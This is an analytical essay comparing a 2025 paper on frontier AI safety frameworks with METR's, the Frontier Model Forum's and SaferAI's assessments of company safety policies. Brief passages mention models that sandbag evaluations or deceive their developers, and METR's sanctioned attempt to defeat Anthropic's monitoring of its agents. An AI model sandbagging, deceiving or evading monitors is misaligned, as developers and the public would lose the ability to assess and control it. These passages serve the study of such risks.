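# "Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks": its reception and how it compares with other analyses of company safety frameworks

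## What the paper says and why it was written

A safety framework is an AI company's policy for identifying, assessing and reducing severe risks from its most advanced systems. *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025) summarises what companies, governments and researchers thought at the time about how to write an effective one. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced AI, lists the 38-page paper as its own research. The institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, nine days after the paper's submission to the preprint server arXiv; the abbreviation UK AISI fits both names. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, from October 2023, has a similar title but is a separate document.

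### What a safety framework does

The core of most frameworks is a conditional promise. The company sets a capability threshold, which is a level of ability that would make a model dangerous. It tests its models for that ability and states beforehand what protections it will put in place if a model reaches the threshold.

As a hypothetical example, a company might set its threshold at a model that could guide someone who has taken one university biology course through making a dangerous virus. Its framework might then forbid releasing any model that reaches the threshold until the company has installed filters against such requests and outside testers have failed to get around them. Models below the threshold would need only the ordinary precautions.

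The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, argues in its brief *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that specifying thresholds, tests and safeguards in advance allows a company to respond to safety problems in a principled and coherent way. A company that has just spent a great deal of money training a model, and whose rivals are about to release theirs, is badly placed to decide at that moment how much danger to accept.

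According to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, company safety frameworks focus mainly on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyber capabilities, and models that act autonomously, though some developers also consider other risks.

### The Seoul commitments and the Paris deadline

Companies began publishing frameworks on their own initiative in September 2023. On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung, China's Zhipu AI and the United Arab Emirates' Technology Innovation Institute among the signatories.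 Signatories without a framework agreed to publish one before the next summit, due in France in early 2025.

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in an archive of AI governance documents, has eight numbered paragraphs under three outcomes: companies manage risk effectively, are accountable for doing so, and are appropriately open with outsiders. The most demanding promise, in the fourth paragraph, is that a signatory will not develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard can keep its risks below set thresholds. But the commitments are voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government "as appropriate". The text also leaves open how to measure a model against the thresholds and what counts as an adequate safeguard.

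Supporters of the Commitments saw the gap and expected others to fill it. Ben Garfinkel, director of the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI, predicted in the UK government release that the Commitments would speed up the creation of shared standards. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Prize winner who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed them and added that, because they were voluntary, other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

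*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (September 2024) counted only four companies with a published framework: Anthropic, OpenAI (December 2023), Google DeepMind (May 2024) and the smaller developer Magic (July 2024). Magic was not one of the original 16 signatories, so 13 signatories had yet to publish the framework they had promised, about five months before the deadline.

UK AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI responded with an invitation-only conference for about 100 people in the San Francisco Bay Area on 21 and 22 November 2024. The finished frameworks were due less than three months later, but basic questions were still unsettled. In the call for submissions, which the AI Security Institute's *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks* reproduces, the organisers asked who should set thresholds and why, how existing tests might fail to reveal a risk, which models warranted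 what level of security, and what help a company would need if it had not yet produced a framework.

Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson wrote for the same deadline, but they submitted their paper on 5 February 2025, only five days before the summit opened in Paris. The preprint server lists it under March, which suggests that it appeared there only after the summit. Drafts may have reached some companies earlier, but a firm that relied on the public version could hardly have used it for a first framework. The paper makes better sense as help with revisions. The Commitments allow signatories to change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain the change publicly.

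The deadline seems to have prompted many companies to act. On 7 February, further signatories were added to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the UK government's official page for the text. In March, METR, a research non-profit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, reported in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that four companies had joined since Seoul and that twelve had published frameworks, three times as many as the previous September. Some signatories had produced other kinds of documents. According to METR's index of these documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks. Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on devices.

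### The three areas of a framework

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety framework into three core areas (risk identification and assessment, risk mitigation, and governance) and identify emerging practices in each. The Commitments aren't divided this way, but their paragraphs fit fairly naturally under the same headings and give a good idea of what a framework has to cover.

**Risk identification and assessment** means finding out how a model could cause severe harm and how close it is to being able to. Under the Commitments, in AGORA's copy, a company assesses its models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It considers what a model can do, the setting in which people will use it, how well the safeguards work and, where appropriate, results from outside testers. The company must also explain how it chose its thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable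 situations, and monitor how close each model is to crossing a threshold.

Signatories may define a threshold by a model's capabilities, by an estimate of risk, by the safeguards in place or by the setting of use, as long as it is possible to assess whether a model has crossed it. Capabilities are the easiest to check, because a company can give the model a set of tasks and count the successes. But thresholds are meant to prevent harm, and the harm that follows from a capability depends on who has access to the model, what else they would need, and how many of them would try. A threshold stated as risk, such as a one-in-a-thousand chance per year that the model contributes to a catastrophe, addresses harm directly, though nobody can estimate that number with much confidence. The conference organisers asked in 2024 whether thresholds should rest on capabilities alone, and a year later the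 *International AI Safety Report 2025* still found many frameworks that did not explicitly link capabilities to their potential impact in the world.

Tests can also miss an ability that a model has. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a UK AISI post that presents the paper to developers, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues list two open questions: whether testers are drawing out everything a model can do, and whether future models might "sandbag", or deliberately perform below their ability. Either problem could lead a company that follows its framework exactly to release a model that has crossed the threshold.

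**Risk mitigation** covers what the company does about the risks it has found. The Commitments give two examples: changes to how a system behaves and security controls for unreleased model weights. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests hinders customers who use it through the company's own service, but a thief with the weights can retrain it until it stops refusing. A framework therefore needs strong security even if its models refuse reliably.

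Signatories also agree to write down the procedure they will follow when a model meets or exceeds a threshold. They may continue only if they assess that the residual risk, the risk left after safeguards are in place, would stay below the threshold. Each company makes that assessment itself, and the Commitments set no standard of proof for it.

Much of Buhl's other work concerns that missing proof. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an earlier paper that she led, advocates safety cases, which are widely used to argue that a system is safe. A safety case consists of a precise claim about what "safe" means, the evidence, and an argument that connects the two. According to the UK AISI post, a framework states broad policies for all of a company's systems, and a safety case tests one system against them. A developer about to release a model could write a safety case to show that the model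 meets the conditions in the developer's framework, then send it to outside critics, who would look for flaws in the argument.

According to the 2024 paper, rudimentary safety cases were already feasible, but those for future systems would probably require significant research breakthroughs. Nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case, as the post acknowledges. A company can therefore promise to keep residual risk below a threshold well before it has any rigorous way to show that it has done so, and wording the promise more clearly would not give it one.

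**Governance** covers who is accountable within the company and what outsiders get to see. Signatories undertake to assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources, and to keep their internal arrangements under review. They promise public transparency, except where information would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They should still share what they cannot publish with trusted actors, including their home governments. They must also explain how, "if at all", governments, academics, civil society and the public help assess the company's risks and its adherence to its own framework. Because of the words "if at all", a signatory that involves no outsiders can meet this requirement by saying so.

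Governance matters in a framework because a threshold has no effect unless someone in the company has the authority to hold back a product when a test result is bad. Companies' record on earlier promises gives some reason to worry. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study which found that AI companies had kept previous voluntary commitments inconsistently. They did best on measures such as watermarks for AI-generated content and worst on the security of model weights, which is one of the two mitigations that the Commitments single out.

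### What "emerging practice" claims

The paper calls a practice "emerging" if it appears promising and is gaining recognition among experts but has not become a standard. A stronger claim would have been hard to support in February 2025, when the oldest framework had been in force for about 17 months. There was no record of accidents, or of accidents avoided, to show whether one way of writing a threshold protects people better than another, so informed opinion had to substitute for results.

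There was also little of that opinion to collect. The Frontier Model Forum brief, written when only a handful of firms had published frameworks, described an emerging consensus about their purpose and core components and a clear need for further research and established guidance. Government guidance consisted of the Commitments and the UK's 2023 document, which already recommended that companies specify risk thresholds in advance and commit to particular mitigations at each. Research organisations had only recently begun to publish on frameworks. Buhl and colleagues describe frameworks as novel and rapidly developing, and offer their paper as an overview of work to date and a starting point for discussion.

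"Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks" is intended for people at AI companies who are writing or improving a safety framework. It does not rank companies, and its purpose differs from that of METR's inventory of what published frameworks contain.

The paper does not set a legal standard either. Its closest official basis is the fifth paragraph of the Commitments, in which signatories promise to help develop "emerging best practice", international standards and the science of AI risk, and to take account of all three in their own work. A company could consider each practice in the paper, reject them all and still have kept that promise. The paper's own term, "emerging practices", is weaker than the one in the Commitments because it leaves out "best".

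## How the paper differs from METR's and the Frontier Model Forum's analyses

When Buhl and colleagues submitted their paper in February 2025, METR was already recording what companies had published in their safety frameworks, and the Frontier Model Forum was setting out what its member companies thought a framework should contain. The three analyses cover many of the same documents and list similar parts, so they are easy to confuse, but they support different conclusions. If a practice appears in METR's tables, companies have written it down, but it may not work, and people outside those companies may not think well of it.

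### What METR counts

METR first published "Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies" in August 2024, describing what Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies had in common and including excerpts from them. It released updated editions in November 2024, March 2025 (METR, 2025) and December 2025, the last of which covers twelve companies.

METR goes through nine elements in the same way. It defines the element in a sentence or two, quotes the passages in which companies deal with it, usually with a page number, and records in a table which policies contain it. Two of the nine concern the conditions for halting deployment or development. For the other seven, METR reached these counts in December 2025:

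| Element | What METR looks for | Policies (of 12) | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of ability that would pose severe risk and require new safeguards | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Model weight security | Measures to keep unauthorised people away from the weights | 11 | Naver |
| Deployment mitigations | Measures against misuse of a model's dangerous abilities | 12 | None |
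| Full capability elicitation | An intention to test models without underestimating them | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Evaluation timing and frequency | Timelines for when and how often to test | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Accountability | Internal and external oversight of the policy | 12 | None |
| Updates | An intention to revise the policy over time | 12 | None |

In August 2024 every framework in the inventory had capability thresholds. Of the nine companies METR has added since, three have frameworks without them. METR says that Cohere and NVIDIA emphasise domain-specific risks and do not focus solely on catastrophic ones; Cohere's list includes insecure code and illegal discrimination. The number of frameworks has quadrupled, but some of the newer ones are quite different from those that introduced the idea.

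The low figure for elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full abilities, matters because without it a model may score poorly only because the testing was inadequate. In METR's table, Magic and xAI both have capability thresholds but no commitment to full elicitation. This means they have set thresholds without committing to test thoroughly whether a model has crossed them, a combination that is easy to miss in a table that counts each element separately.

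Counting also treats vague promises the same as precise ones. All twelve policies count as having a provision for updates. Microsoft commits to an explicit discussion every six months of how its framework may need to improve, and its Chief Responsible AI Officer must review any change before the company adopts it. G42, an Emirati AI company, promises an annual external review. Naver, a South Korean internet company, writes that its framework "will be continuously updated to keep up with changing environments". It is hard to see what would break Naver's promise, whereas Microsoft would break its own by going seven months without a discussion.

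METR doesn't claim that the counts measure quality. In its first note, it calls the report "descriptive, not prescriptive." It also warns there that it may have overlooked a relevant element, and that a gap between a company's policy and the regulations quoted beside it doesn't necessarily mean the company is breaking the law. The quotations are therefore the more valuable part of the inventory, because a reader who doubts a tick in the table can check it against the company's own words.

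### Guidance from the companies' own association

The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief of November 2024 is openly prescriptive. It divides a framework into five components: risk identification, thresholds, assessments, mitigation and governance. The Forum drew these from the Seoul commitments, its members' published frameworks and expert advice, and presents them as "a preliminary consensus among member firms". The brief recommends that a framework explain why the company chose its thresholds, how it will test whether a model has reached one and, as far as possible, which safeguards it plans to apply at each. It also suggests specific testing intervals, such as a new assessment for every twofold, fourfold or sixfold increase in capabilities.

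The wording is looser on how companies police themselves. Frameworks "may list" a company's commitments for ensuring internal compliance, to the extent feasible and if no other governance document covers them. They should specify internal and external oversight "as appropriate".

In April 2025 the Frontier Model Forum began a series of technical reports on putting frameworks into practice. Its *Publications* list includes four, on capability assessments (22 April), risk taxonomy and thresholds (18 June), mitigations (30 June) and third-party assessments (4 August). In its introduction to the series, the Forum argues that harmonised practice would give companies clear expectations and let outsiders compare developers' assurances. The reports are closer to surveys than the 2024 brief was. The Forum describes the one on capability assessments as a snapshot of "emerging industry practices", nearly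 the same phrase as in the 2025 paper's title. But a practice can be emerging in the industry simply because several companies have adopted it, whereas the paper's definition also depends on expert opinion.

The Frontier Model Forum's membership is both its main advantage and its main weakness. In June 2025 it had six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), all of which had written frameworks. Its publications can therefore cover things that are hard to learn from published policies. Its *Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), for instance, covers safeguards that members are still researching as well as those already in use. It also documents the safeguards' known limitations, which people who have tried to make them work are well placed to identify.

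The same people are badly placed to judge whether their own employers promise enough. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) is an example. It accurately describes clauses in which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each kept some room to relax or reconsider safeguards if other developers did without them. It also includes the conditions attached, such as the requirement that OpenAI confirm that relaxing a safeguard would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledge the change. The report explains how such flexibility could increase risk, but it does not call any member's clause too generous. One approach it suggests is that developers commit to standards as strict as the current industry baseline, which would permit lax standards if the whole industry were lax. To its credit, the report acknowledges that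 the public, not just developers, should decide how much risk is acceptable.

The Frontier Model Forum also has a reputation to promote. In a letter in its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025), its executive director claims "a key role in pioneering frontier AI frameworks". That is truer of some of its members than of the Forum, which published its brief on the components of a framework more than a year after Anthropic had published a framework.

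### Independence and evidence

METR is much more independent of the companies than the Forum is, but it isn't a detached observer. It introduced the concept of these policies in 2023 and argued that they were a promising way to reduce catastrophic risk. On its index page, *Published company policies*, METR offers to talk with developers who are considering a policy and links to example frameworks it drafted, again warning that they are not recommendations. It also needs companies' cooperation for other work. Its *Updates* include a three-week attempt in early 2026 to defeat Anthropic's internal monitoring of its AI agents, which METR could hardly have made without Anthropic's permission.

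The 2025 paper comes from a government institute, which gives it distance from commercial interests. But the British government helped launch the Seoul commitments, so it had some stake in the frameworks succeeding. None of the three groups is fully independent of the effort it describes.

The three analyses also draw on different evidence. METR works from what companies have published, so a good idea that no company has adopted cannot appear among its common elements. The Forum adds the experience of members' staff and outside experts. Buhl and colleagues look beyond companies, and can count a practice as emerging even if most companies don't follow it. This is the paper's most distinctive contribution, because it lets them give weight to a practice before the industry has adopted it. However, their choices are harder to check than METR's counts, which anyone can compare with the quotations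 beneath them, because expert recognition depends on which experts are asked.

### One practice in three analyses

Capability thresholds illustrate the difference well, since most frameworks are built around them. METR's figure of nine out of twelve shows that they are common, and the quotations show that the nine define them very differently. Anthropic's threshold for biological and similar weapons is the ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. Magic, a small developer of coding models, sets one of its cyberattack thresholds at a tenfold cut in an expert attacker's cost of finding new vulnerabilities or breaking critical infrastructure. G42 describes a biology threshold in general terms as capabilities that could "facilitate biological security threats", though elsewhere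 it specifies helping someone with only introductory biology to develop a weapon.

xAI's entry is the oddest. For biology and chemistry its policy requires a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions before deployment. That is a test of whether the model refuses. A model that could design a pathogen but nearly always declined to do so would pass, and a far less able model that answered freely would fail. METR counts this policy as having capability thresholds, and the policy does contain thresholds, but this one measures a safeguard.

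The Frontier Model Forum's publications are more useful on how a threshold should work. Its brief of 7 February 2025, *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, compares four kinds. Compute thresholds, based on the amount of computation used in training, are easy to measure but serve at best as a first filter, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from less computation. Risk thresholds work in aviation, where regulators have long records of failures that AI developers lack. Capability thresholds are a compromise between the two. Outcome-based thresholds start from a catastrophe and depend on whether a model would uniquely enable someone to cause it. Meta had published its outcome-based approach four days before the brief.

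By June the Frontier Model Forum was describing two thresholds in sequence. When a model crosses the first, an "enabling capability threshold", the company must apply the second, the acceptable development or deployment threshold, to the model with its safeguards in place. Crossing the first therefore does not forbid release. At the second stage OpenAI, for example, asks whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

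The June report also discusses what baseline a model's risk should be measured against, a problem that METR's count does not show. METR quotes an OpenAI threshold that compares a model's help to novices with the tools available in 2021, and an Amazon threshold that compares a model with other publicly available research and tools. Suppose that a novice has a 2% chance of making a certain weapon, that successive models from different companies raise it to 4%, 6% and 8%, and that a company treats an increase of 5 percentage points as intolerable. The third model is over the limit if it is measured against the original 2%, but no model is over if each is measured against the one before it, even though the novice's chance has quadrupled. The Forum calls this "risk creep". It also notes the counterargument that a fixed baseline could hold back a careful company while less careful rivals release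 equally capable models, and it does not say which baseline is better.

Capability thresholds probably qualify as an emerging practice as Buhl and colleagues define the term, since the Forum had already called them current best practice in its 2024 brief. Risk thresholds could also qualify because experts support them, even while companies find them too hard to use and an inventory of common elements would leave them out.

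### Revisions

METR replaces its inventory with a new edition as frameworks change, and the Forum adds new publications to its earlier ones. The preprint server lists only one version of the 2025 paper, dated 5 February 2025. The lack of updates is a handicap for a survey of current thinking. Anthropic's framework was then at version 2.0, and METR's index of company policies lists seven later versions, up to 3.4, that the paper could not have covered.

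METR's inventory is also ageing. The latest edition listed in its updates, dated 9 December 2025, used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which is five versions behind the newest in METR's own index. Its counts are still the most recent of the three analyses, but Anthropic's current policy is a better source for what the company promises today.

### References between the three

The Frontier Model Forum cites the paper in a footnote to the April 2025 introduction to its technical reports, alongside METR's "Common Elements" and the Forum's own 2024 brief. The footnote supports a sentence about agreement on the broad structure of frameworks and continuing variation in how companies implement them. The introduction does not discuss any practice that the paper identifies. The text of the June report on thresholds, where the paper would have been relevant, mentions METR's 2023 primer on the subject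 but not the paper. The February brief does not mention the paper either, but this means little because the authors had submitted it only two days before.

METR does not cite the paper in any of the 63 notes to its December 2025 edition. Most of those notes refer to technical research on what models can do or to companies' own documents, so the omission is weak evidence that METR thought the paper unimportant. The Forum cited METR's inventory as early as November 2024, as a source of examples for each component of a framework. An inventory is useful for this because it puts the exact words of a dozen companies in one place.

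## How the paper differs from ratings that score companies

The analyses by Buhl and colleagues, METR and the Frontier Model Forum don't show whether Microsoft's safety framework is better than Naver's. Several groups have tried to answer that kind of question by scoring each company's framework against set criteria.

### The grading rubric

In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, published five months before the 2025 paper, Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed seven criteria for grading frameworks. The criteria cover whether a framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it, whether the company will follow it, and whether outsiders can check. They have 21 indicators in total, and each criterion receives a grade from A to F.

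Credibility is the most demanding criterion. A high grade requires strong reasons to believe that the company's thresholds, tests and safeguards would reduce catastrophic risk, and following current best practice is not enough. Under the rubric, the ideal framework might even lean towards training no frontier models until someone can formally verify that they are safe. The 2025 paper sets a lower bar, so a company could adopt every emerging practice and still deserve a poor grade for credibility if those practices were too weak.

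Alaga and his co-authors did not grade any real company. Their sample table gives marks to five unnamed frameworks as an illustration. For real grading, they suggested surveys of outside researchers, audits with access to confidential information, or Delphi studies, in which participants give grades, discuss their reasons at a workshop and may change their minds. They admitted that many of the criteria are hard to measure objectively, and that a low grade might not help a company work out what to change.

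### How SaferAI scores frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, scored twelve companies on 65 much narrower criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. They took the criteria from an earlier paper that adapts risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power to AI. Three of the six authors also worked on that paper, so to some extent they are grading companies against their own proposal.

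SaferAI rates twelve companies on 65 criteria, making 780 judgements. For each one, it publishes a score, the relevant quotations, its reasoning and a suggestion for improvement. The possible scores are 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%. A firm promise ("we will") scores higher than a discretionary one ("we may consider").

One criterion, for example, is whether a company has described the most risk it is willing to accept. Meta scores 75% because it lists specific outcomes it must prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. Google DeepMind scores 10% because it refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase.

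SaferAI weights the criteria by importance and combines them into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total. In the March 2026 revision of the paper, Anthropic comes first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, G42 with 24% and Meta with 21%. The other eight companies score 20% or less, and Cohere is last with 8%. The median is 18%.

Even that median overstates the industry's performance, because SaferAI scores only companies that have published a framework. It names six others, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had promised one but not published it. If those six were scored as zeros, the median would be 13.5%.

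The paper also gives a "peer ceiling" of 51%, the score a company would get if it adopted the best provision from the twelve frameworks on every criterion. This is the weighted average of the highest scores on each of the 65 criteria, using the usual weights. Suppose there were only two equally weighted criteria, and one company scored 90% and 10% while another scored 10% and 90%. Each company would average 50%, but the ceiling would be 90%.

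| Dimension | What SaferAI looks for | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Ways to find known and unknown risks and to model how they lead to harm | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | A stated limit on acceptable risk, with thresholds for dangers and safeguards | 17% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | Security, protections against misuse and loss of control, and continued monitoring | 21% | 54% |
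| Risk governance | Clear responsibility, oversight, audits and openness | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest in governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could borrow board committees, risk officers and internal audits from banking or aviation, but mostly haven't. In risk analysis, even the best provisions score badly, perhaps because nobody has yet worked out good methods. A company could therefore improve its governance this year, but better risk analysis may have to wait for research.

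The ceiling shows that some company has already made each of these promises in writing, but not that one company could keep them all. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the top score belongs to a company outside the five that SaferAI considers leaders in model capability, and the paper acknowledges that such companies may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. Taking the highest of twelve judgements on each criterion also tends to select any that were too generous.

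SaferAI's first ratings, published in October 2024, covered all of a company's public documents, including research papers and the reports that accompany new models. SaferAI has since narrowed its assessment to frameworks, partly because a research paper may describe something a company did only once, and partly because large companies publish much more than small ones. A change between a company's 2024 and 2026 scores could therefore be due to the new method rather than anything the company did.

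### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, grades companies on more than their frameworks in its AI Safety Index. The winter 2025 edition has 33 indicators in six domains, according to Stelling and colleagues. The institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) appears to be part of the evidence behind it. This table places companies' arrangements, such as OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group, beside a measure from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Several entries read "No safety framework publicly found", so the table includes companies that SaferAI would leave out.

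SaferAI rates Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, while the Index puts Google DeepMind ahead. AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that the Index and AI Lab Watch also count work such as safety research, while SaferAI counts only promises in the framework, where Meta is more explicit about how it models risks and monitors models after release.

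That explanation is reasonable, but a one-point lead wouldn't mean much anyway. SaferAI's paper gives G42's governance score as 38% in its results and 42% in its discussion, so differences of a few points are too small to support a ranking, though the gap between Anthropic and Cohere is surely real.

### An example: when to stop development

All twelve companies accepted the Seoul commitments' promise to halt, but not all of them repeated it in their frameworks. METR finds conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Amazon, Naver and xAI have only deployment conditions, Magic and NVIDIA have only development conditions, and Cohere has neither.

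A promise not to deploy a model doesn't remove every danger. METR points out that a company that keeps training may end up with a dangerous model whose weights it can't protect from theft. Some problems, such as a model that deceives its developers, may be possible to detect and correct only during training.

The eight promises to halt development that METR counts vary a great deal. G42 writes that development "must be paused" if the company can't reach the necessary level of security. NVIDIA mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" but doesn't say when that would be.

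SaferAI looks for a clear policy of putting development on hold until the required safeguards are in place, and its highest score is 50%, which four companies share. Stelling and colleagues find a weakness in each:

- OpenAI promises to halt development at its "critical" threshold but doesn't say whether it would withdraw a model already in use.
- Anthropic, in the version they assessed, promised to pause training but used weaker language about deployment.
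- Meta would stop only if its model "uniquely" enabled a catastrophe, so the existence of an equally dangerous model from a rival could keep Meta's below the threshold.
- xAI says that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable".

Most of the twelve frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when they discuss pausing. Executives usually make the final decision, and at OpenAI they can also accept any remaining risk.

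It is strange that xAI is among the top four. METR doesn't count its framework as having a condition for halting development, and xAI's wording is the discretionary kind that SaferAI says it marks down. Microsoft writes that it will pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it can't sufficiently mitigate, yet it scores no more than 25%. There may be a good reason for the difference. SaferAI publishes its reasoning on each company in an appendix, so anyone who doubts the scores can dispute them.

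In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which removed its commitments to pause regardless of what other developers did. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic published extensive reasons for the change. METR's count dates from December 2025 and SaferAI's scores are based on version 2.2, from May 2025, so neither reflects the change.

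The change might hardly affect Anthropic's total score from SaferAI. The criterion on halting development makes up a little over 3% of the total. If Anthropic fell from 50% to zero on that criterion and nothing else changed, its total would drop by about 1.6 points. That would put it just behind OpenAI, but readers couldn't tell from the overall scores that the company had withdrawn such an important promise. In METR's table, the figure could fall from eight to seven at most.

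### Objections to scoring

The most obvious objection is that SaferAI judges only what companies publish, so a careful company with a short framework can score worse than a careless one with a long framework. Stelling and colleagues accept this, and mention that xAI released Grok 4 without the usual safety report even though its framework had promised to share test results. They reply that they chose practices companies ought to document publicly, so a low score is a fair criticism of the framework even if the company does better in private. This justifies the scores as ratings of documents, but Anthropic scoring four times as high as Cohere doesn't show that it is four times as safe.

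SaferAI checks whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good, so a company can earn credit for a capability threshold that it has set far too high. The *Grading Rubric* is more ambitious because its credibility criterion has graders judge whether the framework would work. But graders could easily disagree about that. They are more likely to agree on SaferAI's easier questions, such as whether a company has said how often it will test its models.

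Scoring still involves judgement, particularly about whether a vague passage deserves 25% or 50%. At SaferAI, one researcher scored three of the dimensions and another scored governance, then two more reviewed everything for consistency. The whole process took place within SaferAI, which discloses in the paper that it had also helped G42 write the framework that came third. Publishing the quotations and reasoning is a better safeguard than the internal review. The outside surveys or Delphi studies that Alaga and his co-authors proposed would add the independence that SaferAI's process lacks.

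Finally, criteria from aviation and nuclear power may not suit AI. SaferAI's ideal company would state its limit as a probability and an amount of harm, such as less than a 1% chance per year of causing more than $500 million in damage. None of the twelve companies does so, and it's doubtful that any could calculate whether it was within such a limit. Stelling and colleagues reply that they mean the benchmark to be aspirational, that low scores may be natural in such a young field, and that regulators and investors may reasonably expect the assurance they get from other dangerous industries. They also concede that managing AI risks well may require methods that don't exist yet. The objection is therefore strong for numerical risk limits but much weaker for governance, since an AI company can appoint a risk officer as easily as a bank can.

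How much the low scores matter also depends on what frameworks are for. Flexible wording may be sensible if a framework mainly helps a company to learn, because nobody knows which practices will work, but it is a serious defect if outsiders are supposed to hold the company to its promises. Stelling and colleagues don't choose between these purposes, but they conclude that current frameworks suit learning better.

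### What guidance can do without scores

Buhl and colleagues don't grade companies, so they can leave a disputed question open, while a rater has to take a side. For instance, Google DeepMind's score fell after the company began allowing itself to weigh its models' added risk against that of competitors' models. SaferAI has a good argument for marking this down, since each company that relaxes its standards gives the others an excuse to follow. But the Frontier Model Forum's argument that a fixed standard could hold back the more careful companies is also serious, and a score can't reflect both. Someone writing a framework may find an account of the disagreement more useful than a lower score.

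SaferAI's suggestions for improvement are also guidance, which makes the contrast with the paper less sharp. Each suggestion addresses a particular company's wording, so it is more specific than any general paper could be.

The 2025 paper puts little public pressure on companies because it gives guidance without scores, and a company that ignores it doesn't fall in any ranking. Alaga and his co-authors hoped that public grades would start a "race to the top". Stelling and colleagues say that research supports the idea that companies respond to public evaluation, but their evidence is thin. The four works they cite are mostly about corporate reputation in general, and one, a study of contraceptive use among Nigerian schoolchildren, must have been cited by mistake.

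Scores are also better for noticing when a company weakens its commitments. In February 2025, xAI committed in its framework to have outsiders test its safeguards and to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases. By August, it had dropped the first commitment and said only that it "may notify" the authorities. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds gave doubling the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress as an example, but its replacement refers vaguely to "historical rates". Both companies still count as having capability thresholds in METR's inventory, but SaferAI lowered their scores on the affected criteria.

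## Who has cited the paper, what criticism applies to it, and whether it shaped policy

Only five works clearly cite Buhl and colleagues' paper, and three of them come from its authors or their institute. Citations are the most easily checked sign that the people who write safety frameworks and laws have found the paper useful.

### What the citing works use it for

The two independent citations are brief. The Frontier Model Forum cites the paper in an April 2025 footnote to support a remark that frameworks agree in structure and differ in detail. SaferAI cites it in the March 2026 revision of its ratings paper to support the point that standards for managing AI risk are still immature. SaferAI's citation is fair, since the cited paper calls frameworks novel, but it does not describe the practices that paper identifies.

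The paper appears more often in a series that over 100 experts help to write for policymakers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, cited it twice in their update of November 2025: once for the fact that some developers consider risks beyond the usual ones, and once for the fact that frameworks vary in scope and detail. In the full report of February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cited it four times, for these points:

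- Frameworks share many similarities but differ in key respects.
- Most concentrate on the same few kinds of risk.
- They vary in how they define tiers of risk, how often companies test their models, how much margin they leave between a test result and a threshold, and how far their promises go. One company may promise to delete a dangerous model's weights where another promises only to pause.
- Several new initiatives describe how developers manage risk.

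For every point but the last, they also cite METR or the Frontier Model Forum. The last citation is odd because the initiatives include the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, both of which came out after Buhl and colleagues submitted their paper. The paper can therefore support only what the sentence says about company frameworks.

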